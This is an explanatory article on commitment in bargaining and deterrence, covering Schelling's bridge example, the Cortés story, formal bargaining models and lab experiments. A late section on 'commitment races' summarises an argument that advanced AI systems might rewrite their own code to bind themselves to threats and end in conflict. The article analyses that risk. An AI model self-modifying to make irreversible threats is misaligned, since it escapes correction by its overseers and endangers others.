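# The Strategic Value of Eliminating One's Own Options in Bargaining and Deterrence

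## How having fewer options can leave a player better off

In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, a player can sometimes do better by giving up an option. A general who destroys the bridge behind his own army can no longer retreat over it. If the enemy sees this and calls off an attack, the general is better off without the bridge. Game theorists call such a step a commitment, meaning an action that fixes or limits what the player will do later. A player can give up an option by making it impossible or by making its consequences bad enough that the player would not choose it. Economists and political scientists have found the same pattern in wage talks, tariff negotiations, alliances and nuclear deterrence.

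The American economist Thomas Schelling (1956) gave the classic statement of this idea in *An Essay on Bargaining*: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". When two sides bargain, there is usually a range of deals that both prefer to no deal. Each side would give way rather than lose the bargain, and each knows this about the other, so economists had concluded that the outcome was indeterminate. Schelling looked at how negotiators respond to this. If one side visibly loses the ability to concede, the other must concede or get no deal.

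In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection from 1993, Schelling says he first had the idea that bargainers can gain by binding themselves in graduate school, where he read reviews of the founding book of game theory but not the book itself. He then spent five years in Europe and Washington working on the Marshall Plan and other negotiations over foreign aid and military matters, and saw the tactic used all the time. He wrote up the idea after moving to Yale in 1953.

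Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, a history of Schelling's thinking, traces the essay to the question of how the United States could demonstrate its commitment to the "free world", which dominated Washington in the mid-1950s. But Fontaine also finds that bargaining with allies over aid influenced Schelling more than the contest with the Soviet Union did. One of the essay's main examples supports this. An American government that is free to strike the best aid deal it can ends up conceding, because its partners know it would rather concede than break off talks. If Congress fixes the terms by law and then adjourns, the same government has a firm position. Schelling listed the threat of massive retaliation among his subjects on the first page, but the essay is not a work of nuclear strategy. He turned to that after spending the summer of 1957 at the RAND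 Corporation, a centre of American military research. The essay reached a wide public when Schelling (1960) reprinted it as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*.

### Why a lone chooser cannot gain this way

The claim that having fewer options can help a player sounds wrong because it is false for a person choosing alone. Suppose she has a set of options S, and each option a is worth u(a) to her. She picks the best, so the set is worth V(S) = max u(a) over all a in S. If some options are removed, leaving a smaller set T, the best option in T was already in S, so V(T) cannot exceed V(S). She loses nothing if she would never have picked the removed options, and she is worse off if her favourite was among them.

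The proof relies on the assumptions that her aims stay the same between trimming the set and choosing from it, and that each option is worth the same whether or not the others are available.

Other people can make the second assumption fail. Suppose her result, u(a, r), depends on both her own action a and another person's response r. If that person sees which actions are available to her before responding, the response is r(S) when she has all her options and r(T) when she has fewer. The best action in T was also available in S, but it was paired with a different response there, so the inequality no longer follows, even if neither person is foolish or confused.

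### The bridge game

In a simple numerical example, an army defends ground with a river behind it and a single bridge across the river. An attacker decides whether to attack, and if it does, the defender either fights or retreats over the bridge. Each side prefers outcomes with higher numbers.

| Outcome | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2 | 1 |
| Attack, defender retreats | 1 | 2 |
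| Attack, defender fights | 0 | 0 |

The defender most wants to be left alone, but would rather retreat than fight. The attacker most wants to take the ground without a battle. A battle is the worst result for both.

Backward induction solves such a game by finding what the last player to move would choose, then working back to the first move. With the bridge standing, a defender under attack moves last and retreats, because retreating yields 1 and fighting yields 0. The attacker foresees the retreat, and so expects 2 from attacking and 1 from staying put. The attacker therefore attacks, and the defender ends up with 1.

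Without the bridge, a defender who is attacked has no choice but to fight. The attacker now gets 0 from attacking and 1 from staying put, so it stays put and the defender gets 2.

So the defender has gained 1 by losing the ability to retreat, even though no attack comes and the army never needs to retreat. Removing the bridge matters only because it changes what the attacker expects would happen after an attack.

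If the defender keeps the bridge and only announces that he will fight, the announcement is not credible. A threat or promise is credible when the player will have no better choice, when the time comes, than to carry it out. While the bridge stands, the defender has a better choice, which is to retreat, and the attacker knows it. Schelling explains in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military force, that once the bridge is burned, the enemy no longer has to consider what the defender would prefer to do in the face of an irresistible advance.

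Game theorists took some time to handle this properly. Suppose one writes the game with the bridge as a list of plans, with no account of who moves when. Then "the defender plans to fight, the attacker stays away" is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of plans from which no player gains by departing alone. The attacker would lose by switching, and the plan to fight does the defender no harm as long as no attack comes. Yet the defender would drop that plan as soon as the attacker moved. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that theorists learned from Schelling's examples how much gets lost when they strip out timing and information in this way. Reinhard Selten in 1975, and David Kreps and Robert Wilson in 1982, later introduced concepts that deal with the problem. Selten and his co-author John Harsanyi credited Schelling with being the first to point out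 how much the ability to make firm commitments matters.

A penalty on retreat would also work if it were larger than 1, because retreating would then be worth less than the 0 from fighting. If the penalty deters the attacker, the defender never incurs it. The defender still gains from destroying the bridge if the demolition itself uses up less than 1 of the payoff. But destroying the bridge deters only an attacker who sees that it is gone before deciding. An attacker who has not heard will attack, and the defender will get 0, the worst result in the table. The defender also gets 0 against an attacker who is determined to come regardless, and would have done better by keeping the bridge and retreating.

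The attacker can also benefit from having one of its own outcomes made worse. Suppose its army is starving where it is, so its payoff from staying put falls from 1 to −1. It will now attack even if a battle is certain, because a battle gives it 0. A defender who understands this has no reason to destroy the bridge, so it keeps the bridge and retreats. The attacker gets 2, instead of the 1 it would have got before, when the defender would have destroyed the bridge. Schelling ended his 1956 essay with a version of this result, as an abstract picture of how weakness can be strength in bargaining.

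The defender benefited from being able to destroy the bridge at a moment of its own choosing, which is itself an option, so fewer options are not necessarily good in themselves. A defender who never had a bridge does as well as one who can destroy it, but a defender with a bridge and no explosives does worse. The power to bind oneself can also be a liability. Schelling constructed a pair of linked games in which one player can extort a commitment from the other, who would have been safe if the first had known that the other could not make one.

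### Unconditional commitments, threats and promises

Closing an option can serve several purposes, which Schelling distinguished using small games in which two players, North and East, each have two moves.

The simplest kind of commitment is unconditional, which fixes a player's move whatever the other player does. Suppose there are two possible deals, one better for North and one better for East, and both players get nothing if their moves don't match. If North commits first to the move that leads to its preferred deal, East accepts that deal because the alternative is nothing. If both commit at once to their own preferred deals, both get nothing. Committing first gives North the same benefit as moving first.

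A threat is an announced response that would harm the other player. Schelling noticed that many so-called threats need no commitment. Someone who says he will fight if attacked, and who would obviously want to, is only giving information about his own incentives. Commitment is needed when he would rather not carry out the threat when the time comes, as with a threat to call a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Moving first does not help with such a threat. In Schelling's example, North wants to upset the status quo, and East can stop it only by committing to hurt North if North moves and to leave North alone otherwise. If East just fixes its own move in advance, North gets its way.

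The bridge game counts as a threat. The army blows up the bridge unconditionally, but doing so commits it to a response, fighting, that follows only if the attacker attacks.

Promises are announced responses that benefit the other player. In Schelling's example, both players would like to cooperate, but whoever moves second can do better by cheating. The first player expects this and refuses to cooperate, so both lose. The second player would therefore gain by giving up the option to cheat. Schelling notes that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. This right helps a corporation borrow, because lenders would avoid a borrower that no court could force to repay. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him, but neither of them can find a way to make the oath binding.

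A successful threat can also require little sacrifice, however terrible the threatened action, because the player who made it never has to carry it out. But a player whose promise succeeds still has to keep it, as a borrower has to repay a loan after receiving it.

A player often needs to commit to both a threat and a promise. In another of Schelling's games, East's threat alone achieves nothing, because North expects East to exploit its compliance, which would be worse for North than the punishment. East must bind itself both to punish refusal and not to take advantage of compliance. Schelling applied this to deterrence in *The Strategy of Conflict*, where he argued that a threat of massive destruction restrains an enemy only if it comes with an implied promise to spare him if he behaves.

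### Binding oneself against others and against oneself

People also close options to guard against their own future choices rather than an opponent's. The economist Robert Strotz analysed this in a paper of 1955–56, at almost the same time as Schelling was writing on bargaining. As Fontaine recounts, Strotz imagined a person who makes the best plan for her spending over future years and later gets the chance to reconsider. If she foresees that she will want to depart from the plan, she can sensibly either "precommit", by removing the future options that conflict with her present intentions, or choose a different plan that takes her future disobedience into account.

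The two kinds of binding look alike, but the lone-chooser argument fails for a different reason in each. Strotz's spender violates its first assumption because her aims change between planning and acting. The defender at the bridge has stable aims and no weakness of will. Both before and after the demolition, he would rather retreat than fight.

Giving up an option can help a player control their own later behavior or influence an opponent, but only the second requires the other side to know about it. In one of Schelling's examples from the late 1950s, a smoker takes a holiday deep in the wilds without cigarettes, which works just as well if nobody else hears of it. An army that secretly destroys its own bridge loses its means of retreat without influencing the enemy.

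Schelling himself later connected the two kinds of binding. From 1976 he sat on a National Academy of Sciences committee on substance abuse, and in essays from around that time he treated a person struggling with a habit as two selves who take turns in control and use against each other the tactics he had described between states. On that view, a smoker's evening self is another player, and the morning self hides the cigarettes from it. This is a useful way to model self-control, but we can learn very little about whether an adversary will back down from evidence about self-control, such as whether people stick to savings plans.

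### Did Cortés burn his ships?

The standard historical example fits the theory poorly, and much of it did not happen. In the story, Hernán Cortés, the Spanish conqueror of Mexico, burned his ships on landing so that his men would have to win or die.

Cortés disabled his ships without burning them. In *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, dated October 1520, he wrote that he had them stranded on the coast. Navarrete (2019), in *Destruir las naves, una decisión estratégica*, a historian's account for the five-hundredth anniversary, dates the episode to early August 1519. The Spaniards bored through the hulls or ran them aground, and used some of the timber for the fort at Veracruz. They kept the metal fittings, which nobody could have replaced in Mexico. Wood was easy to find, so the expedition could build ships again, and about a year and a half later it launched a small fleet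 on the lake around the Mexica capital. It could equally have used the fittings to build ships for a voyage home, so Cortés had made retreat harder without ruling it out.

In his letter, Cortés explains that he disabled his fleet because he feared his own soldiers would otherwise mutiny and leave him almost alone. Some were friends of Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, whose orders Cortés had defied. Others had seen how many people lived in the country and how few Spaniards there were. Four men had already confessed to a plot to seize a ship and sail for Cuba. Cortés says nothing in this passage about impressing the Mexica, the audience in the popular story. By his own account, he hid his reason from his men with the pretext that the ships were no longer seaworthy.

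Unlike in the bridge game, no attacker saw the empty harbour and decided not to attack. Cortés mostly removed other people's options. His own were already bad because, as Navarrete points out, Cortés's revolt against the governor had exposed him and his captains to a death sentence, and only a conquest rich enough to win the king's pardon could save them. Navarrete also doubts that Cortés decided alone and thinks he more likely had the consent of his chief captains.

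The early accounts disagree on the details. Mexica Podcast's *Burning the Boats and Sinking the Ships!*, a popular summary, compares several of them. The soldier Bernal Díaz, writing some fifty years later, remembered a group of men discussing the plan with Cortés and agreeing to it. Francisco de Aguilar, another member of the expedition, wrote that Cortés secretly sent someone to drill holes in the ships. The number of ships lost ranges from six or seven to nine. The sources that discuss the motive at any length mostly agree that Cortés wanted to stop the governor's faction from going home. The stranding did not fully cut off escape, since by Cortés's own report four Spanish ships from Jamaica appeared off the coast eight or ten days later.

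It is less certain how the story that Cortés burned his ships began. Navarrete calls the burning a romantic invention of later centuries. *Getting it right (2014)*, a blog post on the error, instead supports the historian Hugh Thomas's suggestion that somebody misread a word in an old manuscript. Restall (2016), in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero*, traces the heroic legend of Cortés from his chaplain's admiring history of 1552 through centuries of patriotic verse, including two Spanish poems from 1765 and 1778, both titled *The Ships of Cortés Destroyed*, one of which won the Royal Academy's annual poetry prize.

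Schelling's argument rests on reasoning and does not depend on the example of Cortés, who does not appear in the 1956 essay. A decade later, Schelling did cite an ancient commander, the Greek general Xenophon. His example fits the theory much better, although the account comes from Xenophon's own history of the campaign. Facing an attack he had not sought, Xenophon positioned his men with an impassable ravine behind them. When he attacked a hill that others held, he deliberately left the defenders a way out.

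## Bargaining by binding oneself, and what happens when both sides do it

Schelling used a house sale to show how a buyer who limits what she can afford to pay can get a price close to the seller's minimum. The house is worth $20,000 to her. Schelling gives no figure for the seller, so suppose he would rather keep the house than take less than $15,000. Both gain from any price in between, but nothing about the house or the two people determines the price. If he insists on $19,000, she knows he would take $18,000 rather than lose the sale, and he likewise knows she would pay $17,000 even if she insists on $16,000.

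The buyer would like to pay $16,000. She can say that this is her limit, but the seller knows what the house is worth to her and has no reason to believe her. If she wants the house because it is near her business, she could make the claim true by moving the business, but then she would gain nothing by buying the house at $16,000. In Schelling's solution, she makes an enforceable bet with a third person that she will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if she does. Buying at $16,500 would then cost her $21,500 in all, so she would refuse. Since the seller must now choose between $16,000 and no sale, he accepts $16,000.

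She never pays the forfeit, because she keeps to her limit. Any forfeit above $4,000 would have worked, since $4,000 is the most she could gain by buying the house just above the limit. Choosing the limit is riskier, because if the seller's minimum had been $17,000, there would have been no sale, even though both of them would have been happy with $18,000. The seller also has to learn of the bet in time.

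### Penalties, delegates and legislatures

The bet's weak point is the third person. He collects only if the buyer exceeds her limit, which she doesn't intend to do, so his claim is almost worthless to him. The seller can offer him a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if he refuses. If he accepts, the buyer and seller are back where they started. Schelling concluded that owing a penalty to a third person mostly shifts the negotiation to that person, in the hope that he is harder to reach or has less reason to concede. The buyer can make the bet harder to cancel by betting with many people at once. Schelling also imagined firms that would specialise in holding such claims and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

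A buyer can also negotiate through a delegate who has no power to concede. In another version of the house sale, a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, so nobody can raise the limit before then. Delegates can also help because their incentives differ from those of the people they represent. An insurance company's threat to sue over a small claim may be more credible than a motorist's, because the company has a reputation to protect in all its later claims. Different incentives can also hurt, since an employee whose pay depends on reaching a deal, whatever its terms, will concede too easily.

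Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy tested delegation in a 2001 experiment based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, report that either side benefited from sending a delegate whose incentives the other side could see.

Leaders can bind themselves through the people they answer to. In Schelling's example, a union wants $2 an hour and expects the firm to offer $1.60. Before the talks, its officials persuade the members that the firm could easily pay $2, and perhaps that any negotiator who gets much less is incompetent. The officials then cannot settle for much less without losing their posts or their control over the members. The firm therefore faces the threat of a strike that the officials can no longer prevent, even though they created the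 pressure for it.

A committed bargaining position is easier to hold when it rests on a principle. A union that demanded $2.07½ would struggle to explain why it could not take a few cents less. It could more plausibly refuse to give up a rule, such as a cost-of-living increase, that happens to produce that figure.

In the American aid talks that Schelling described, Congress gave the government a firm position by fixing the terms in law. The political scientist Robert Putnam developed this idea in 1988 in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, which treats international bargaining as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other at one level, and at the other each needs approval at home from a legislature, a party or the public. Putnam called the deals that would win approval at home a country's win-set. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

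Suppose two governments must share a cost of 100, and each would pay up to 70 rather than see the project fail. The first might then pay anything from 30 to 70. If its legislature will approve at most 40, the range shrinks to between 30 and 40, which favors the first government. But if the second country's legislature also sets a limit of 40, they can raise only 80 and the project fails. A small win-set therefore strengthens a government's bargaining position but can prevent an agreement. Putnam also pointed out that a government can sign a deal in good faith and then fail to get it ratified, which he called involuntary defection.

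The other side can try to loosen a negotiator's commitment, for example by showing that a phrase such as "proportionate contributions" has several meanings, so that nobody can tell whether the negotiator has kept to it. In wage talks, a firm can do this by offering fringe benefits that have no clear equivalent in wages. When an opponent wants to concede, Schelling advised helping him by finding an argument that the concession is consistent with what he said before.

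### When both sides try

If only one side can bind itself, it gets the price it wants. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone regards "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The buyer gets his price by saying "$16,000, cross my heart" before the seller says the same about $19,000. Schelling then supposed that these people bargain by letter, and that each promise takes effect when its author signs it. If the letters cross in the post, both sides discover that they have bound themselves to incompatible prices, and there is no sale.

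Whether this risk is worth taking depends on how likely the attempts are to succeed. Suppose two players have 100 to divide, and will split it evenly unless one of them binds himself to a demand of 80. Each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the other. If only one succeeds, he gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both succeed, they get nothing. A failed attempt carries no penalty.

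If both players try, each has a probability s(1−s) of being the only one to succeed. The one who succeeds gets 80 and the other gets 20. Both fail with probability (1−s)² and get 50 each. Each player's expected result is therefore 100s(1−s) + 50(1−s)², or 50(1−s²). If only one player tries, then with probability s that player gets 80 and the other gets 20, and otherwise each gets 50. The player who tries expects 50+30s on average, and the one who holds back expects 50−30s.

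| Chance of success (s) | Both hold back | Try, other holds back | Both try | Hold back, other tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | 59 | 45.5 | 41 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 68 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 77 | 9.5 | 23 |

If the opponent holds back, a player always does better by trying. If the opponent tries, trying is better only when 50(1−s²) is larger than 50−30s, which is true when s is below 0.6. In that case the players are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by trying whatever the other does, but both end up with less than the 50 each would have had if neither had tried.

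When s is above 0.6, the game becomes chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield and both standing firm is the worst result. A player who knows the other will try does better to hold back. In each of the two stable outcomes, one player tries and the other holds back, and each player prefers the outcome in which the other holds back.

If the players have no way to settle who should hold back, each may choose at random whether to try to bind itself. This is stable when each tries with probability 0.6/s. Since an attempt succeeds with probability s, each player ends up bound 60 per cent of the time. Both are bound, and get nothing, 36 per cent of the time. Each expects to get 32 on average. These three figures do not depend on s, because players try less often when commitments are more reliable. More reliable commitments therefore do not raise the risk of deadlock here.

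The prisoner's dilemma also covers a wider range of s when players can demand more. For a demand of d, it extends up to s = (d−50)/50. If players can demand only 60, it ends at 0.2, because holding back against a successful opponent still yields 40. If they can demand all 100, it covers every value of s below 1, because a player who holds back against a successful opponent gets nothing, which is no better than a deadlock.

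A shared convention can settle a game of chicken. Myerson uses the example of two people who come across something worth 9. A lone claimant gets 9, anyone who defers gets 0, and if both claim it, each loses 1. With no convention, in the equilibrium where both choose at random, each claims it nine times out of ten and expects to gain 0, because conflict uses up the prize's whole value. If everyone recognises one of them as the owner, the owner claims it and gets 9, while the other defers and gets 0, which is no worse than before.

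A convention about whose turn it is to hold back does not work in the prisoner's dilemma, because the player who is supposed to hold back would still do better by trying to commit. The players have to remove the means of commitment instead. Schelling suggested that two sides who both fear a stalemate may agree to negotiate in secret, so that neither can publicly stake its reputation.

### What happens when commitments may fail

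The example takes the demand and the chance of success as given. Vincent Crawford, an American economist, modeled Schelling's idea more fully in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). Two bargainers first announce demands at the same time. Each then privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, and decides whether to do so. If one backs down, the other gets what it demanded. If the demands are incompatible and neither backs down, they reach no agreement. In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2010) frames the problem as one in which neither player knows beforehand whether an attempt at commitment will succeed.

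Crawford showed that two fully rational players can deadlock in this way. Each announces an aggressive demand, hoping that its own cost of backing down will turn out high and its opponent's low. Sometimes both costs turn out high, and the players lose a deal they both wanted even though neither made a mistake.

Deadlock depends on this uncertainty. Chlaß and Miettinen note that bargaining is efficient in models where everyone knows the costs and a player can always choose to pay them. The players make compatible demands, and commitment affects only how much each gets.

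Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a more pessimistic result in 2008. In their model, each player can attempt a commitment, at a small cost, or wait to see what the other does. If each attempt succeeds with a probability q below 1, both players try to claim everything and end in conflict with probability q². So if nine attempts in ten succeed, 81 per cent of negotiations fail.

They demand everything because a smaller claim gains them nothing. If the opponent has successfully claimed the whole amount, a smaller claim conflicts with that just as a full one does. If the opponent's attempt has failed, a player gets whatever she has claimed, so she gets the most by claiming it all. Waiting is no better, because it yields nothing against an opponent who succeeds and only an ordinary bargain against one who fails.

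If attempts to bind oneself never fail, Ellingsen and Miettinen found instead two outcomes in which one player takes everything and the other gives way, and a third with a high probability of conflict. A player who is certain that the opponent will succeed has no reason to try if doing so has even a small cost. The cost also matters when success is nearly certain. Suppose the players are dividing 100, split it evenly if both attempts fail, and each succeed with probability q. Trying when the opponent also tries then adds 50q(1−q) to a player's expected result. That is 4.5 when q is 0.9 but only about 0.5 when q is 0.99, so an attempt that costs 1 is worth making only in the first case.

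Ellingsen and Miettinen's later paper, *Tough negotiations* (2014), lets commitments wear off at random and players make new ones. The players hold out against each other until one commitment lapses, so they suffer delay instead of a single all-or-nothing deadlock. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* studies attempts to commit that rarely bind. As both players' power to commit shrinks towards zero, the result approaches a generalised form of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise that in its simplest form maximises the product of the two sides' gains.

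Commitment can be more damaging when there are more players. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) studied groups in which each member can declare the smallest share it will accept for its vote, with some chance that the declaration binds. An earlier version, *Commitment and conflict in multilateral bargaining* (2020), found that a large enough group cannot sustain efficient commitments under a unanimity rule, while every equilibrium is efficient under any majority or supermajority rule. Under majority rule, a member who demands too much risks being left out of the winning coalition, which cannot happen when every member must agree.

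### Bargaining with someone who might be obstinate

Bargainers can also hold out without binding themselves. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two players, each of whom is either rational or, with some small probability, obstinate. An obstinate player demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Neither player knows which kind the other is, so a rational player has a reason to act obstinate in the hope that the other will give up.

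*Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020), a survey of this literature, sets out the simplest case. Both players have made demands that add up to more than there is to divide, and either can give in at any moment. Both lose by waiting, because money that arrives later is worth less. A rational player cannot plan to give in at one known moment, since the opponent would wait for it. Instead, each gives in at a random time, at a constant rate that makes the opponent indifferent between waiting and giving in.

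Write αᵢ and αⱼ for the shares that players i and j demand, and rᵢ for the rate at which delay costs player i. Player j must then concede at the rate

λⱼ = rᵢ(1 − αⱼ) / (αᵢ + αⱼ − 1).

The numerator is what player i loses by waiting to accept j's offer, and the denominator is what she gains if j gives in. Suppose both demand 80 out of 100 and payoffs lose 3 per cent of their value with each day of delay. By waiting a day, a player loses 3 per cent of the 20 on offer, or 0.6, but she gains 60 if her opponent concedes. She is indifferent between waiting and accepting if the opponent concedes with a probability of about 1 per cent a day.

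The longer a player holds out, the more likely she seems to be obstinate. If each player has a 0.1 probability of being obstinate at the start and neither has conceded after 230 days, both are certain that their opponent is obstinate, because any rational player would have conceded by then. A rational player's expected payoff is only 20, the same as she could get by conceding on the first day.

A more modest demand makes a player stronger. Suppose two equally patient players are dividing 100. He demands 60, she demands 80, and each is obstinate with probability 0.01. She can accept 40 at any time, while he can accept only 20, so she loses more from each day of delay. She will wait only if he is likely to concede soon, so if he does not concede, she soon suspects that he is obstinate. His reputation for obstinacy therefore grows twice as fast as hers. To make up for this, she must be likely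 to concede at once if she is rational. Overall, she concedes immediately with probability 0.9. He expects 56 and she expects 40.

Abreu and Gul found that the delay disappears as obstinate players become very rare, if those players' demands vary enough. Two equally patient players each get half, and otherwise the more patient one gets more. The economist Ariel Rubinstein had derived the same division in 1982 for players who alternate offers. Abreu and Gul's result does not depend on the order of offers, provided that both sides can make them frequently.

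This result depends on both players possibly being obstinate. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a 1991 result of Myerson's in which only one player might be. If both players are patient, the one who might be obstinate can get nearly everything an obstinate player would demand, however unlikely he is to be obstinate.

Shinsuke Kambe's 1999 variant is closer to Schelling's idea, and its timing resembles that of Crawford's model. All players start out rational, make their demands, and then become stuck to them with a probability the other side knows. Unlike in Crawford's model, they choose compatible demands and agree immediately, because demanding too much would put a player at a disadvantage in the contest that followed. The power to commit still affects the division. Under Kambe's conditions, if two equally patient players have chances of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of becoming stuck, the first gets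 two-thirds.

In 2002, Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel objected to Abreu and Gul that alternatives to a deal can remove the incentive to look obstinate. Suppose a player's opponent demands 80 out of 100, but she can leave and get 30 elsewhere. If she is convinced he will never give way, she will leave rather than accept 20. He gains nothing by convincing her, so two rational players bargain normally from the start. Fanning and Wolitzky point out that the objection is weaker when obstinate players may make moderate demands, which the other side prefers to leaving.

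A less plausible feature of the Abreu and Gul model is that a rational player who changes her demand at all reveals that she is rational and might as well concede completely. Real negotiators often lower their demands a little at a time. In Dutta's model, from *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, concessions are costly and the players' own demands determine how strongly they have committed. Familiar bargainers agree at once, but there are also equilibria with delay, in which the players gradually change their demands.

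### What people do in experiments

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. Two participants stated their demands at the same time. If the demands were incompatible, they entered a second stage in which the demands stayed fixed and either side could give in at any moment. In some treatments, participants did not know whether they faced another person or a computer that always made the same demand and never conceded. In a control treatment, they always faced a person.

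Participants made the computer's demand more often when others could mistake them for the computer. This supports the model's main idea, that the possible presence of an obstinate player gives everyone else a reason to imitate one. Embrey and colleagues also found that some participants demanded exactly what the computer's demand left over. But many participants still asked for an equal split, and agreements took longer than the theory predicts.

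Chlaß and Miettinen tested binding commitments more directly, with 288 students in Jena. Pairs divided 12 euros in an ultimatum game. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. One group played the plain game, in which a self-interested responder should accept almost any offer. In a second group, the responder could first bind herself to a minimum, and the proposer saw that minimum before making an offer. She should then demand 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the 2 euros he would get without a deal. A third group let both players bind themselves at the same time. Each participant played 16 rounds, always with a different partner.

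Responders used their power to commit, but made modest demands. Their commitments averaged about 6.45 euros over the two groups, and the most common was an equal split of 6. No responder demanded 10, although proposers in the experiment asked for at least 10 for themselves 39 times. Proposers also bound themselves, mostly to half, even though the theory predicts that they gain nothing by doing so because they can wait and take whatever the responder's demand leaves.

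The ability to commit did not cause more deadlocks. In the later rounds, almost every pair in both commitment groups reached a deal, while rejected offers remained common in the plain ultimatum game. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain this best. A responder who claims nearly everything leaves the proposer almost no choices, and a proposer who resents this may refuse.

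These results count against the prediction that people who can bind themselves will always claim as much as possible. They are weaker evidence about negotiations in which the two sides disagree about what is fair, because half each is an obvious way to divide 12 euros. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a harder case, which Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf studied in 1979. Pairs divided the chance of winning a prize that was worth three times as much to one player as to the other. Agreements clustered around equal chances and around a 75 per cent chance for the player with the smaller prize, which makes the expected winnings equal. Many pairs agreed only near the deadline, and some never agreed. When the prize was worth the same to both players, they always split the chances equally.

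In a 2020 experiment by Tom-Reiel Heggedal and colleagues, outside options worked only partly as Compte and Jehiel had predicted. Having these options made participants less likely to imitate an aggressive computer, but participants used them too often, so bargaining became no more efficient.

Data from real markets also fit the models only loosely. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise field studies that use detailed records of offers, including some from eBay. These studies find the delays and failed deals that the theory predicts. But where the theory predicts that one side eventually gives in, real bargainers more often compromise, split the difference or break off for good.

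### Commitment races

If the first side to bind itself wins, both sides have a reason to do it early, perhaps before they understand the situation. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this could be dangerous for advanced AI systems that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. Such a system will threaten others when it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless doing so would invite too many more. Two such systems would therefore each want to commit before learning of the other's commitment.

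What matters in the race is how much an agent has learned about the other when it commits, not necessarily clock time. If it learns that the other has already committed, its best response may be to give in, so it may prefer to fix its policy before it finds out. Some decision theorists favour "updateless" agents, which follow the policy that looked best before they received their information. An updateless agent does not give in to a threat just because it has learned of it. But it has to choose its policy at some point, and Kokotajlo argues that it faces pressure to do so before it has thought for long enough.

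In his example, two AI systems think briefly about bargaining and then, meaning only to defend themselves, modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. But one regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most that each could hope for. When they meet many years later, each sees the other's demand as an attack, and neither can back down from war.

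Kokotajlo argues that even an advanced AI might not see this coming, because foresight takes time and the race rewards agents for thinking less before they commit. All the agents would be better off if everyone thought for longer before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the others. He does not claim that disaster is the normal outcome, and he wrote that he was not certain the problem was a big one. A year later he added a note calling it one of the most important things to think about.

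Others object that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo answers that people are bad at binding themselves. A toddler who threatens to hold her breath until she gets candy cannot really do it, while an AI system might be able to rewrite its code so that it had to carry out its threats. Such a system might also be harder to punish and care less about its reputation. But this reply assumes that the other side can tell that the code has changed and that nobody can change it back.

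A different reply is that an agent with sensible policies does not need to hurry. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed that an agent should sometimes reject unfair offers, just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose the agent considers an even split of 100 fair and the other side demands 80. If the agent accepts with a probability slightly below 62.5 per cent, the other side expects slightly less than 50 and would have done better to ask for half. If the other side instead asks for 55 because it sincerely considers that fair, the agent accepts with a probability of almost 91 per cent. Their disagreement then creates a risk of failure of about 9 per cent instead of making war certain.

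This would help with Kokotajlo's example, since two agents with similar standards would usually reach a deal. It offers less protection against an opponent that has already bound itself to demand 80 and cannot respond to incentives, because rejecting that offer more than a third of the time only costs the agent money. Kokotajlo has said he is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists, even in theory.

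Another proposal is a compulsory waiting period between announcing a commitment and being bound by it, during which an agent could see what others had announced and withdraw. This would prevent the accident of the crossed letters, in which both sides bind themselves without knowing that the other has done so. But two players who had each announced a demand for 80 would still be in a game of chicken when the waiting period ended, because the delay would not determine which of the two incompatible demands should be withdrawn.

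## Making the other side see and believe that an option is gone

Closing an option helps a player only if it changes what the other side expects. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) credit Schelling with requiring that the commitment be irreversible and that the rival reliably learn of it. The rival must also learn of it in time, understand what it means and still be free to act differently.

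A defender who burns the bridge behind his army may still fail to deter an attack. The attacker's scouts may arrive after the attack has begun. They may see smoke without realising that the army had no other way across. They may suspect that the defender has hidden some boats, much as Cortés kept the fittings from his ships. Or the attacking general may know that the defenders cannot retreat but have orders to advance that he cannot change.

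In the bridge game, the defender gets 1 by retreating. If he burns the bridge, he gets 2 if this deters the attacker and 0 if it does not, so burning it is better only if it deters the attacker more than half the time. Suppose the attacker must learn of the fire in time, understand it, believe it is final and be able to call off the attack, and each of these has an independent 90 per cent chance. All four then happen about 66 per cent of the time, and the defender expects 1.3 from burning the bridge. If each chance is 80 per cent, all four happen only 41 per cent of the time. He then expects 0.8 and would do better to retreat.

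### Bagwell's result

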